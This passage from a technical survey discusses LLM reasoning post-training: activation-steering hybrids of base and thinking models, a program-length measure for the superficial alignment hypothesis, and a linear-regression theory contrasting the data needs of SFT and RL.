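3. The base model then solves new problems while the thinking model reads along. Where both would choose the same next token, the program writes it. Where they disagree, the thinking model's activations select a category, and the program adds that category's vector before the base model chooses.

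The vectors work like the persona directions in the previous section, but for steps of reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues call the result a hybrid, and measure the share of the gap it closes:

recovery = (hybrid − base) / (thinking − base)

They tested nine pairs of models on three sets of maths problems. The fairest comparison is between three thinking models that all started from Qwen2.5-32B. These are their scores on MATH500, a 500-problem selection from MATH:

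| Thinking model | How it was trained | Base | Hybrid | Thinking model | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | RL | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |
| DeepSeek's distilled 32B model | SFT on traces | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | SFT, then RL | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14% |

Recovery averaged 76% across all sizes and tests for the four models trained with RL. The paper gives 11% for SFT, but that figure appears to include QwQ-32B, and the four distilled models alone average about 8% in its table. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mostly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, while distillation teaches it new ones.

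Control experiments on two Open-Reasoner-Zero models, with 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, support the claim about RL. The full method recovered about 77% of the gap on two tests. Choosing the category at random reduced this to 20–28%, and replacing the vectors with random ones of the same length made the models perform worse than with no steering.

The small amount of steering doesn't by itself rule out that the thinking model helped the hybrid with answers, though. The program steered only about 5 to 12% of tokens in the RL pairs, which Venhoff and colleagues say is too little information to pass on the answers. But in a 500-token solution, steering 10% of the tokens with one of 15 vectors makes 50 choices of almost 4 bits each, or about 195 bits, and a three-digit answer needs only 10 bits. Nobody trained the vectors to pass on answers, but the thinking model does solve the problem alongside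 the hybrid, so it could have given some help.

The claim about distillation has weaker support. Low recovery could mean that the distilled model reasons in ways the base model can't, or that 15 vectors aren't enough to reproduce DeepSeek-R1's way of writing. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their method for finding the vectors may be at fault. The distilled 32B model also differed from its base more often, so the program steered about 23% of tokens, roughly twice as many as for the RL model.

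The absolute scores also look odd. The distilled model scores 97.5, above the 94.3 found in other reports, even though the paper describes a limit of 2,048 tokens per response. Either the automatic grader was lenient or the limit did not work as described. This affects the size of every gap, but a difference between 60% and 15% should remain.

The RL result agrees with the Countdown experiments, in which RL strengthened habits that Qwen already had. But the model that Li, Cao and colleagues fine-tuned on traces also seemed mainly to become more reliable at what it could already do, although traces are supposed to teach new steps. It was trained on fewer than 5,000 traces, while DeepSeek's distilled models were trained on hundreds of thousands of examples. Steering a base model towards s1, which was trained on 1,000 examples, would help to show whether the training method or the amount of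 data makes the difference.

### The shortest program that does the task

Zhou and colleagues' superficial alignment hypothesis says that fine-tuning adds little to what pretraining taught, but it doesn't say how to measure "little". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose a measure. The complexity of a task T at a score δ is the length in bits of the shortest program P that reaches this score:

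C(T, δ) = min { length(P) : score of P on T ≥ δ }

A program that solves school maths problems without any help would have to contain a lot, including knowledge of English. If the program can read the pretrained weights θ, and they don't count towards its length, the shortest program that achieves the same score has length C(T, δ | θ). The information that the weights contain about the task is the difference between this length and the length of the shortest program that can't read them. In these terms, the hypothesis is that a short program is enough for many hard tasks once it can use the weights.

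No general method can compute the length of the shortest program, but any working program gives an upper limit, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short ones. They wrote Python scripts and didn't count standard libraries toward the length. Each script contained either a prompt, a set of training examples, or a set of small weight corrections such as LoRA.

They used the model itself to compress text, so a token to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits. The response in the first section ("Paris", full stop, end marker) had a total probability of 0.1, so it would take 3.3 bits. The number of bits is the SFT loss in different units. Text that the model already expects takes almost no bits to store and adds almost no information to the model.

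The experiments used checkpoints from the end of the first stage of pretraining, before Olmo 3's midtraining. None of the pretrained models scored above 29.6% on GSM8K without an added program. With a program of 4,358 bits, Olmo 3 32B scored 72.2%. A program this short almost certainly uses a prompt, and the script for that takes 3,704 bits, which would leave 654 bits, or about 82 bytes, for the compressed prompt. A program of about 151 kilobytes raised the score to 78.4%.

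Longer programs brought no substantial further gain. On IFEval, each model reached its best score with a little over a megabyte.

These sizes also show that the number of examples is a poor measure of information. The GSM8K experiments drew on MetaMath, a set of 395,000 examples made largely by rewording the same problems. Vergara-Browne and colleagues put the dataset at about 30 million bits, or only 76 bits per example if that figure covers the whole set. Once the model has learned from a few versions of a problem, it can predict most of the next version.

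They repeated the measurements on models that had finished post-training:

| Model and test | Best score from pretrained weights | Program length needed for it |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, GSM8K | 67.6% | About 625 kilobytes |
| Olmo 3 7B, IFEval | 68.5% | About 3 megabytes |
| SmolLM3 3B, GSM8K | 58.4% | About 6 gigabytes |

With randomly initialised weights, no program took Olmo 3 7B above 1.1% on GSM8K, so pretraining is necessary. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference. Post-training had made the ability easy to elicit, which is not very surprising because both models' post-training included training data for GSM8K and IFEval.

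The SmolLM3 row fits the hypothesis worst. Its program is as large as the model, so using it amounts to replacing all the weights. The score was still 24 points below the 82.8% that the model reached after post-training. An upper limit can't show whether a better program exists or whether post-training added something that pretraining hadn't.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues use their measure to answer two criticisms. Raghavendra and colleagues had objected that scores keep rising with more examples. The new definition allows this because a higher δ can need a longer program. Chen and colleagues had found that a new output layer falls short in maths. For Olmo 3 on GSM8K, however, such a layer is both long and weak compared with other programs, so its failure is weak evidence of how much information the task needs. Both answers use a reasonable measure of information, but the definition sets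 no fixed limit on length or score, so the hypothesis becomes a matter of degree and no single result can refute it.

Nobody seems to have measured the complexity of a task that needs long traces. The two-teacher study allows a rough estimate, since the loss on DeepSeek traces settled at 0.2 to 0.3 per token. At 0.25, a 10,000-token trace takes about 3,600 bits to encode. A thousand such traces take about 450 kilobytes, and 600,000 take about 270 megabytes. A reward for a right or wrong answer supplies at most one bit per attempt. This gives some support to the steering result, since a few bits can pick out a habit the model already has but can hardly describe a new one.

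### A theory of why SFT and RL want different data

*Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects* (Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni, 2026) tries to explain why SFT often does well with a few hard examples while RL uses many of moderate difficulty. It replaces language with a problem that can be analysed, in which the model reads pairs of inputs x and outputs y, related by y = w · x, and has to work out w. Reasoning in this setting means improving the estimate of w over k steps.

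In their version of SFT, training supplies a correct estimate at every step. In their version of RL, which they call outcome supervision, the model makes all k steps by itself and training corrects only the last one.

A one-dimensional case shows the difference. Let s be the typical squared size of x in the task, and a the model's learned parameter. Each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − a·s. Pretraining sets a to about 1/s₀, where s₀ is the value of s in the pretraining data. If the task has the same s, the multiplier is 0 and one step solves it. If pretraining barely covered this kind of input, with s₀ = 0.1, and the new task has s = 1.1, then a is 10 and the multiplier is 1 − 11 = −10. Three steps make the error 1,000 times larger, so reasoning longer makes the answer worse.

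With outcome supervision and w = 1, the loss after k steps is

L = ½ (1 − as)²ᵏ

and its slope with respect to a has size ks|1 − as|²ᵏ⁻¹. For three steps and a multiplier of −10, the slope is 330,000. With a multiplier of 0.1, which means a task the model almost knows, it is 0.000033. A training step small enough to be safe on the unfamiliar task makes practically no progress on the familiar one. SFT avoids this, because each step starts from a correct estimate and errors can't multiply. Its slope grows only in proportion to the distance from the target.

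Javanmard and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision works best on tasks the model has partly learned, and that it needs a lot of data and many training steps to become stable.

In the paper's derivation, SFT fits the model to the training examples in the directions they cover and keeps its pretrained values in all other directions. Examples that are hard for the pretrained model lie in directions that pretraining covered poorly, so training on them changes mainly those directions. Real datasets also cover directions the model has already learned well, and there SFT replaces good values with less accurate ones, an effect the paper calls interference.

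In simulations with interference, adding SFT data first lowered the error and then raised it. The error peaked when the number of training prompts equalled the number of dimensions, 400, and then fell again. With strong interference, it never returned to its earlier minimum. The advice to keep SFT sets small therefore depends on how much the data interferes with earlier learning. Part of the harm from adding data comes from the peak, and nobody knows where that peak falls in a real language model.

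Javanmard and colleagues found the same contrast in a GPT-2-style transformer with 9.5 million parameters, where more data eventually worsened the results of SFT but kept improving those of outcome supervision. However, the model was trained on the same regression problem, not on language.

The theory differs most from practice in its version of RL. Outcome supervision shows the model the correct w and how far off it was, not just whether an attempt passed. This is closer to supervised training on final answers than to RLVR, a simplification that Javanmard and colleagues acknowledge.

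The SFT half of the theory matches the s1 result and the fall in maths scores when Akter and colleagues doubled a mixed-quality SFT set. It doesn't match OpenThoughts, which Javanmard and colleagues cite as support for small datasets even though larger sets kept helping in that study.

The RL half of the theory agrees with more of the experiments. On Countdown, Llama needed examples of checking and backtracking before RL helped it much, as the theory predicts for a task too far from what the model knows. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) likewise describes useful problems as those that a given base model solves sometimes but not always.

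The theory leaves out a simpler reason for this preference in real RL. Many methods have the model attempt each problem several times and compare each reward with the group's average. If all the attempts fail, or all succeed, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. With 16 attempts and a 1% chance of success on each, only about 15% of groups contain a success. At 50%, almost every group contains both successes and failures.
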